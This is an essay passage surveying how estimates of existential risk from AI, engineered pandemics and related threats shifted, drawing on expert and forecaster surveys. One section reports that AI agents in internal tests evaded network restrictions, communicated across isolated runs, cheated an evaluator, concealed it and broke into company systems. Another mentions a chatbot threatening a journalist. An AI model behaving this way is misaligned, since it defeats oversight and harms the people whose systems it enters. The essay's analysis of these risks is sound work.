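The best evidence on whether such advances changed researchers' minds comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Almost all the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next. For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figures below come from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

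| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | "Extremely bad" outcome, median | "Extremely bad" outcome, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two AI conferences | 2061 | 5% | 9% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys, a period of much alarm about AI. The expected date moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the answers.

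The last two surveys also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% both times, from 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. A version of the question that gave people's inability to control AI as the cause got a median of 10% both times. Logically, this estimate should be no higher than the first, because the disasters it covers are a subset of those in the first version. Different people answered the two versions, so the difference in 2022 might have been chance. It appeared again in the much larger 2023 sample, which makes chance less likely and suggests that people find a disaster easier to imagine when the question is more specific.

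The wording of the questions may explain some of the stability. Someone who assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist has no obvious reason to raise their estimate when they learn it will come sooner, unless they think people will have too little time to prepare. Most versions of the extinction question also had no deadline. The surveys therefore mostly measured how dangerous researchers thought advanced AI would be, while ChatGPT seems to have mainly changed when they expected it to arrive.

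Many respondents may also have had no firm view and picked a small round number. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought it asked many questions from an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the published estimates would be too high.

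Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, so it is fair to worry that those already concerned about AI were more likely to take part. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. The strongest part of the reply is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. These people are unlikely to have joined in order to warn about AI.Ворried respondents therefore probably don't explain the 5%, but the figure includes many answers from people who had hardly considered the question.

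Respondents were also poor at predicting AI progress. In 2023 they thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Three years later, OpenAI's results led people to ask whether AI would make mathematicians obsolete. Respondents' estimates also depended on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question. When asked when high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, respondents put an even chance 17 years away. When asked how probable it was by fixed years, they put an even chance 34 years away.

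Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, and a person can favour a slowdown without having raised their estimate of extinction risk.

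### Attention rose much faster than the median

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, publicly expressed deep concern about existential risk from AI. Later that month they and hundreds of other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability and did not rank AI above the other two dangers. Within six months, 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

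Hinton and Bengio matter here because they built their careers on making neural networks work, not on warning about them. They spoke out within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that advances in the technology changed their views. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10–20%. Neither figure shows how much the man's estimate had changed. Eminent researchers can be cited in support of almost any number, since the same list runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

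Public concern was also high by 2026. In an October poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A month earlier, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported another poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

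In 2023, AI risk became a subject for world leaders, but the median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. A risk that large already deserved far more attention than it got in 2016. Researchers' support for more safety work also grew mostly before ChatGPT. The share who thought society should give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in mid-2022 and 70% in 2023.

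*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models to a question about extinction. Language models learn from what people write, so the figure probably reflects published discussion of AI risk more than it adds independent evidence.

### Forecasters expected too little progress

Superforecasters were the most sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, and the outcomes of some of their shorter-range forecasts about AI are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities both groups had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

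| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have made all of them. But the superforecasters underestimated AI specifically, not technology in general. Like the experts, they were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

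Superforecasters who take these results seriously should expect powerful AI sooner, which should raise their estimates of extinction by 2100, but perhaps not by much. In 2022, even when superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction was lower than AI experts' median without that assumption.

The test results provide even less evidence about whether a powerful AI would try to harm people, or succeed. The more accurate forecasters did not hold clearly different views on extinction than the less accurate ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

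### How the LEAP panel changed its forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether they change their minds as AI advances. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In its first wave, in summer 2025, the panel used a ten-point scale to forecast how important AI would be by 2040. Credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their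 AI Timelines* (2026).

The superforecasters also now expected advanced AI at least as soon as the experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. But the importance scale measures how much a technology changes the world, for better or worse, and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

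LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about danger directly. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

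| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's figure for all causes, which avoids the problem with adding medians. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

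If AI makes up 67% of the total risk, it has to rank first, because all the other dangers together make up only a third. At 30%, it could easily rank second to nuclear war or pandemics. The experts gave both answers in the same survey, and only the assumed pace of AI changed, so new members, new funders or new arguments can't explain the difference. This comparison is the most direct evidence available that AI's place in the ranking depends on the technology trend.

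The estimated risk from everything except AI seems to have been about the same with rapid or slow progress. With rapid progress, the total risk was 15% and AI accounted for 10%, which leaves 5%. With slow progress, AI's 2% was 30% of the total, so the total was nearly 7%, which leaves about 5%. These figures are medians, so the subtraction is only approximate, but AI's share seems to have more than doubled almost entirely because AI looked more dangerous.

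The comparison may understate how much the pace of progress matters, because the 2% estimate for slow progress until 2030 also covers the following 70 years, when AI could still become powerful. But it may overstate the effect if people who see two sharply contrasting scenarios side by side feel they should give sharply contrasting answers. The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that it was hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others treated those dangers as separate from AI.

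The 10% estimate is no higher than some earlier ones. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. They were probably more worried than the broader panel four years later because the institute had recruited through existential risk organisations. A reader who compared the two figures without knowing who gave them would think that the danger had fallen.

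Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurred, was as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Some thought these events would serve as warnings and push governments to act before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

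Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released both models.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This would matter for existential risk mainly if AI made such regimes permanent, which the survey did not cover. The forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress.

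### Whether powerful AI would be misaligned

Better AI systems bear on two questions in different ways. If $A$ is the arrival of powerful AI by some date and $C$ is a catastrophe that it causes, then

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A)$$

An Olympiad medal is good evidence about $P(A)$ but little evidence about $P(C \mid A)$, which depends on the AI's goals, how much power it has and how people respond.

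An experiment in April and May 2023 suggests that most of the disagreement lies in the second factor. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community recommended the worried participants, all of whom were specialists. The two groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

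The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had increased after GPT-4.

Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). Dividing the final estimates by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 170 times higher, at 23%, for the worried group.

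The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes, which included large falls in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%.

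The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them by only about 5%. Still, the sceptics were much more willing to learn from real demonstrations than from theoretical arguments.

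In 2024 that evidence was mixed. When Ord wrote his 2020 book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values and tried to win whatever their opponents did. Language models were not inherently agents, so the classic argument about a machine relentlessly pursuing its goal did not directly apply. They had also been trained on a vast amount of text about what people value. Ord thought the problem was no longer how to teach AI about ethics but how to make it care. He also suggested that systems trained on human writing might level off near human ability, at least without a new approach.

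Ord weighed this against the race between the largest technology companies, which he feared would push laboratories to release systems too early. One early result was the chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which threatened a journalist with revenge. Ord thought it was only simulating a character who wanted revenge. He saw government interest as good news, and these changes together left him with a mixed verdict on AI.

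Two of Ord's reassuring points have since weakened. He expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and companies have done so. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to believe that training on human writing limits AI to the level of the best humans. His point about knowledge of human values still stands, but that knowledge does not guarantee that an AI system will act on those values.

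*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a United Nations scientific panel's findings about an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. The panel found that AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

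This is much better evidence about misalignment than a mathematics test score, because the agents did things their makers had tried to prevent. It is not evidence that the agents wanted to take over the world. People stopped the incident, but the panel warned that this offered no assurance about more capable systems. LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, before the panel's brief appeared in September, so the forecasts above could not have reflected its findings.

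Several people who work on AI safety gave high estimates of extinction risk from AI that September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research testing whether its alignment methods work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% but gave no timeframe. They know the systems well, but they chose to speak out, so their estimates can't substitute for a survey.

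Such warnings also don't always mean that someone has come to think AI is more likely to be misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already listed the researcher Paul Christiano at 46% in 2025. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which added a timeframe to his earlier estimate.

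## Biological risks before and after COVID-19

Ord and the subject experts in the 2022 tournament both ranked engineered pandemics next after AI. Ord had finished his book before the COVID-19 outbreak, although it came out in March 2020, just as the pandemic hit Britain and the United States in full force. Bostrom had already ranked an engineered pathogen fifth among the sudden extinction scenarios in 2002, four places above natural disease.

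### The old gap between natural and engineered pandemics

In the Oxford survey of 2008, the median estimate for extinction was 40 times as high for an engineered pandemic as for a natural one. Ord's 2020 figures for existential catastrophe, 1 in 30 and 1 in 10,000, differ by a factor of about 330. The gap nearly disappears for smaller disasters, as the figures from Sandberg and Bostrom and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, show:

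| Estimators | Outcome by 2100 | Engineered | Natural | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | At least 1 million deaths | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| | At least 1 billion deaths | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| | Extinction | 2% | 0.05% | 40 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 1% of humanity dies | 4% | 3.63% | 1.1 |
| | At least 10% dies | 0.8% | 1% | 0.8 |
| | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Biological experts, 2022 | More than 1% of humanity dies | 10.25% | 8.14% | 1.3 |
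| | At least 10% dies | 3% | 0.85% | 3.5 |
| | Extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

Natural diseases have repeatedly killed millions of people, so it is reasonable to expect another such outbreak without assuming any new technology. Extinction would require a disease unlike any in the historical record, and all three groups thought people were more likely than nature to produce one.

How high engineered pandemics rank on recent lists depends on who made the estimates. They made up about 11% of total extinction risk in the 2008 survey and 20% of Ord's total for existential catastrophe. In 2022, they made up roughly 17% of the experts' total but only 1% of the superforecasters'.

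### Why an engineered disease could be worse

In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord estimated that the Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of the world's people and the 1918 flu about 5%. The diseases Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there, or about a tenth of humanity, though their toll is hard to separate from that of war and colonial rule. Humanity's long survival through such disasters suggests that the total natural risk is low. Modern travel spreads diseases faster, but people now have antibiotics, understand germs and live in more parts of the world. Ord could not tell which changes mattered more, so he kept his estimate of the natural risk near its historical level.

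Another reason for the gap is that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and one that kills its host quickly may have less chance to spread, whereas someone designing a pathogen can aim to make it lethal.

Bostrom cited a then-recent accident as evidence that people could make a disease much deadlier without meaning to. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice had produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect humans. Bostrom was also troubled that the researchers had quickly published their work, because he didn't see how open science could keep dangerous findings secret. He hoped that genetic medicine would produce better vaccines, but saw no guarantee that defence would keep up with attack.

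Ord thought the main difference was intent. Scientists who do gain-of-function research make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it, but the result is usually only somewhat worse than the natural disease. Military programmes have tried to make diseases far worse, though a government has good reason not to infect its own people. A cult that wants to kill everyone has no such reason to hold back, but has much less money and expertise.

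Even so, Ord guessed that small groups and individuals would account for more of the century's risk than states, because new techniques in biology soon spread beyond leading scientists. He put little trust in the international treaty against biological weapons, because the Soviet Union had broken it for years and the treaty's budget was about that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made three rough estimates of the risk of extinction from biological weapons and misused research. They took the first, 2%, from the Oxford survey, but considered it subjective and unreliable.

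"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) bases its second estimate on a published 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that risky influenza research in the United States would accidentally start a pandemic. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to cover research in other countries. It assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure it calls "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting existential risk is between 0.00016% and 0.008% per century.

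The third estimate extended the record of past attacks. In biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than $N$ people falls roughly as

$$P(\text{deaths}>N)=N^{-0.5}$$

The formula gives a probability of about 1 in 70,000 that an attack would kill five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of this size would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of about 0.014% per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.005%. Most recorded attacks killed few people or none, so the formula extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

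Ord's 3.3% is about 240 times the highest of these calculated figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie described their models as conservative and said they had left out the main source of future risk, technology that could let many more people build advanced weapons. Nearly all of Ord's figure must therefore come from expectations about future biotechnology.

### Objections to the high estimates

80,000 Hours argues in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* that advanced biotechnology may soon make possible a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity, and perhaps one that kills everyone. Many critics accept that engineered pandemics are dangerous but doubt that one could kill everyone. To do so, a disease would have to reach remote populations and kill even people with rare genetic resistance, while doctors and governments everywhere failed to stop it.

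In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examined Ord's evidence. He found plenty of support for the claims that laboratories leak, that states have built biological weapons and that biotechnology is getting cheaper, but almost none for the claim that any of this could end humanity. The highest death toll considered in a thousand-page review of gain-of-function research for the American government was 80 million, about 1% of the world's population. Ord mentioned the Soviet programme's 9,000 scientists and huge stockpiles but left out an expert's judgment that 20 years of work never gave the Soviets a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle.

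Ord cited Aum Shinrikyo, and so did Millett and Snyder-Beattie, as an example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity. The Japanese cult released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thorstad argued that they misdescribed the cult's aims. Even if Ord is right, the cult's motives don't show that such a group could obtain a weapon capable of causing extinction.

Thorstad also questioned Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, arguing that nobody thinks one of 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would end civilisation. Steven Byrnes, one of several readers who replied, objected that a future natural disease could be far deadlier than COVID-19. He added that Ord's estimates cover a century, and that what amateurs or governments can do now with engineered diseases is weak evidence of what they might do in 2085. This is a fair reply to an argument from past failures, but it doesn't supply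 the missing argument for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered diseases.

Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate has weaker support. One reader found that it rested on two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Another pointed out that the biological experts in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, about a third of Ord's figure, which covers a broader outcome. But those experts were few, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so their views can't be taken as the field's either.

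The experts' 1% also fits poorly with some of their other answers. Williams reports that their median forecast was zero biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, yet put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen 100 times lower than the experts did. The experts may have expected most of the danger after 2050, or from routes the questions did not cover, such as a pathogen released by an AI. They may also not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

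Another critic of Ord's book supported the sceptical case by estimating the probabilities of five conditions for extinction. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be biologically possible (1%), people must become able to make it within a century (10%), and someone must produce and release it (20%). Public health measures must then fail in every major country (10%), and vaccines and treatments must also fail (10%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of 1 in 500,000. Ord's estimate is more than 10,000 times higher.

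This calculation is easier to check than Ord's number, but its result depends heavily on the first guess. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a pathogen is possible, and accepts the other four guesses, gets 1 in 10,000. A reader with a background in biosecurity objected that the limits on natural diseases come from evolution, not physics. The last two conditions are also connected, because a disease that defeated every country's public health measures would probably be hard to treat.

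Outsiders have trouble settling this dispute because the most detailed arguments could help an attacker. Ord told Wiblin that he had held back "quite a lot" when he wrote about the worst possibilities. The public case for a high risk may therefore be weaker than the private one. But outsiders can't check a secret argument for mistakes, and Ord said that nobody should simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things.

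### What COVID-19 changed

COVID-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity. A global catastrophe, as the forecasting studies define it, would kill more than 30 times as many. COVID-19 therefore provided little direct evidence about whether a disease could kill everyone, but a good deal about how societies respond to a pandemic.

Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but the unity during COVID-19 lasted only a few months before people divided along existing national and political lines. He had also thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but felt that neither lived up to his expectations. Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to spend heavily at first and then lose interest, but spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain,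 and even more so in the United States.

Low spending is not clearly bad, however. In the discussion of Thorstad's article, Jeff Kaufman, who works on reducing the risk from engineered pandemics, said that many past biosecurity projects, including some anthrax research, had probably made people less safe. Such projects can increase the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous pathogens. More government spending on sensors or protective equipment would reduce the risk without increasing that number.

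Investigators have not established whether the virus came from a laboratory. Ord wrote in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split, and was surprised that people seemed so indifferent to the possibility that one laboratory's mistake had killed millions. Gain-of-function research continued much as before. A confirmed leak would be strong evidence that research accidents can start global pandemics, but it might do less to change estimates of extinction risk. Ord called gain-of-function research one of his main concerns in 2024, but in the 2020 interview he had attributed little of the extinction risk to it.

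The best news was the speed of vaccine development. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several completely different ones were ready within a year. Ord was also excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a new pathogen before doctors know what to look for. In principle, regular wastewater testing could detect an outbreak before anyone had symptoms.

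The pandemic also showed that diseases spread through the air more than epidemiologists had thought, which strengthened the case for better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in buildings. Cleaner air would work against both natural and engineered diseases, require little of the public, and give attackers nothing they could use. But most of these benefits depend on governments and building owners installing the equipment, so they are still mostly unrealized.

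Ord saw no clear overall change in pandemic risk, even though COVID-19 had made a global disaster much easier to imagine.

### Whether the estimates moved

Nobody seems to have asked the same people to estimate the chance of extinction from a pandemic both just before COVID-19 and afterwards. The closest equivalent is the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Since October 2018, forecasters have been able to estimate the chance that biotechnology will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. In early 2025 their combined estimate was 23%. This is biotechnology's share of the total risk, so it depends partly on how worried forecasters are about other dangers. The group of forecasters also changes over time, which makes it hard to attribute any change in the estimate to COVID-19.

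The expert estimate for extinction from all pathogens was about half as high in the 2022 survey as in the 2008 survey, before the pandemic. But the two surveys asked different questions of differently composed groups. Such estimates can also change considerably without a new outbreak. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell from 0.1% to 0.01% between June and October, while the experts' rose from 0.7% to 1%. Any effect of COVID-19 would have to be very large to be distinguishable from changes like these.

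Several teams in the tournament estimated a 20–24% chance that another disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, based on the historical rate of such events. The median forecasts for a natural disease of that size were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biological experts. Forecasters mostly justified the lower figures by pointing to modern medicine, and one team specifically mentioned faster vaccine development. Two years into the pandemic, at least some forecasters were treating it as evidence that science could limit natural diseases.

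Ord's two assessments provide the only comparison by one person of the risks before and after COVID-19. Since he thought that no risk had changed by a factor of ten or more, engineered pandemics would have stayed above nuclear war and climate change on his list. COVID-19 brought engineered pandemics far more attention, but there is no sign that it is the reason they rank near the top.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

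In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a warning in the journal *Science*. Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main type of molecule. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment. Nobody has made such an organism, and the scientists thought the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

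The scientists said they had been sceptical at first, and some had once hoped to create mirror life themselves. This makes their warning more persuasive than one from people who already specialised in extinction. It is also a clear example of new evidence, because few people had recognised how serious the danger might be, even though it had been a possibility since people first thought about making such cells.

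The warning about mirror bacteria also weakens one reason for doubting that a disease could cause extinction. A pathogen that needs people to survive would die out if it killed them all, but a bacterium that can live in soil or water would not. The scenario resembles gray goo, with living cells instead of machines. The scientists did not estimate a probability, and the main surveys had no separate entry for mirror bacteria, so the warning's effect on the rankings is unknown.

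### AI and the number of people who could cause an outbreak

Ord warned in 2024 that language models could speed up the spread of dangerous biological skills. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to measure the effect. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then repeated the question under different assumptions about AI. The experts' medians included:

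| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. By their own figures, the experts should then have raised their estimate about fivefold.

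A later survey suggests that people did not reason this way. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were a different group, so they may have started from different views. They may also have doubted that a written test measured what a novice could do in a laboratory.

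The nonprofit Active Site had been studying that question in a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the three most important tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate forecasters.

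After learning from the trial's results that AI had helped less than they had thought, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. There is no such before-and-after comparison for COVID-19. The forecasters also said how they would respond if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and their median estimate in that case was 0.7%.

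The trial is only mildly reassuring now. It tested models from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, reports that models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers, whom a trial of novices doesn't cover.

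A lack of hands-on skill may also become less of an obstacle. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, automated laboratories are already reducing the need for years of training, and AI might run experiments without human help within a decade. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* on the risks of combining AI agents with specialised biological software. An attacker with access to such systems might need much less skill than the novices in the trial did.

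AI companies became more cautious in their own assessments. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its third level of safety protections, based on the precautions laboratories take with potentially lethal but treatable diseases. Anthropic did not think the model needed the fourth level, but was unsure how test results translated into real danger. These classifications determine which safeguards a company uses but don't measure the probability of an attack, and a company may raise a model's level simply because it can't rule out the danger.

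The 2025 study's low estimate of 0.4% assumed that major economies would require companies to screen synthetic DNA orders. In early 2026 the United States still had no such requirement, according to Transformer. The Trump administration had also cut nearly a quarter of the staff at the federal health department, which would make natural outbreaks, as well as engineered ones, harder to control.

The effect of a fivefold rise on the rankings depends on whose estimates it multiplies. If it applied equally to extinction, the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for engineered pathogens would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, still below their 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The experts' estimate would rise from 1% to 5%, above the 3% that AI experts gave to AI. Both results are probably too high, because the 2022 forecasts already allowed for some progress in AI. Help with making known viruses would also raise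 the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people more than the risk of extinction, which would require a far worse pathogen than any now known.

If forecasters increasingly count pandemics started with AI's help as AI catastrophes, engineered pandemics could fall in the rankings even as they become more likely.

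## Climate change and why it stayed low as a cause of extinction

Climate change's position in rankings of existential risk has barely changed. Bostrom placed runaway warming last among eleven scenarios in 2002, and Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 in 2020. The organisers of the 2008 Oxford survey left it out, so the evidence is limited and consists mostly of the judgments of two philosophers who both worked at Oxford.

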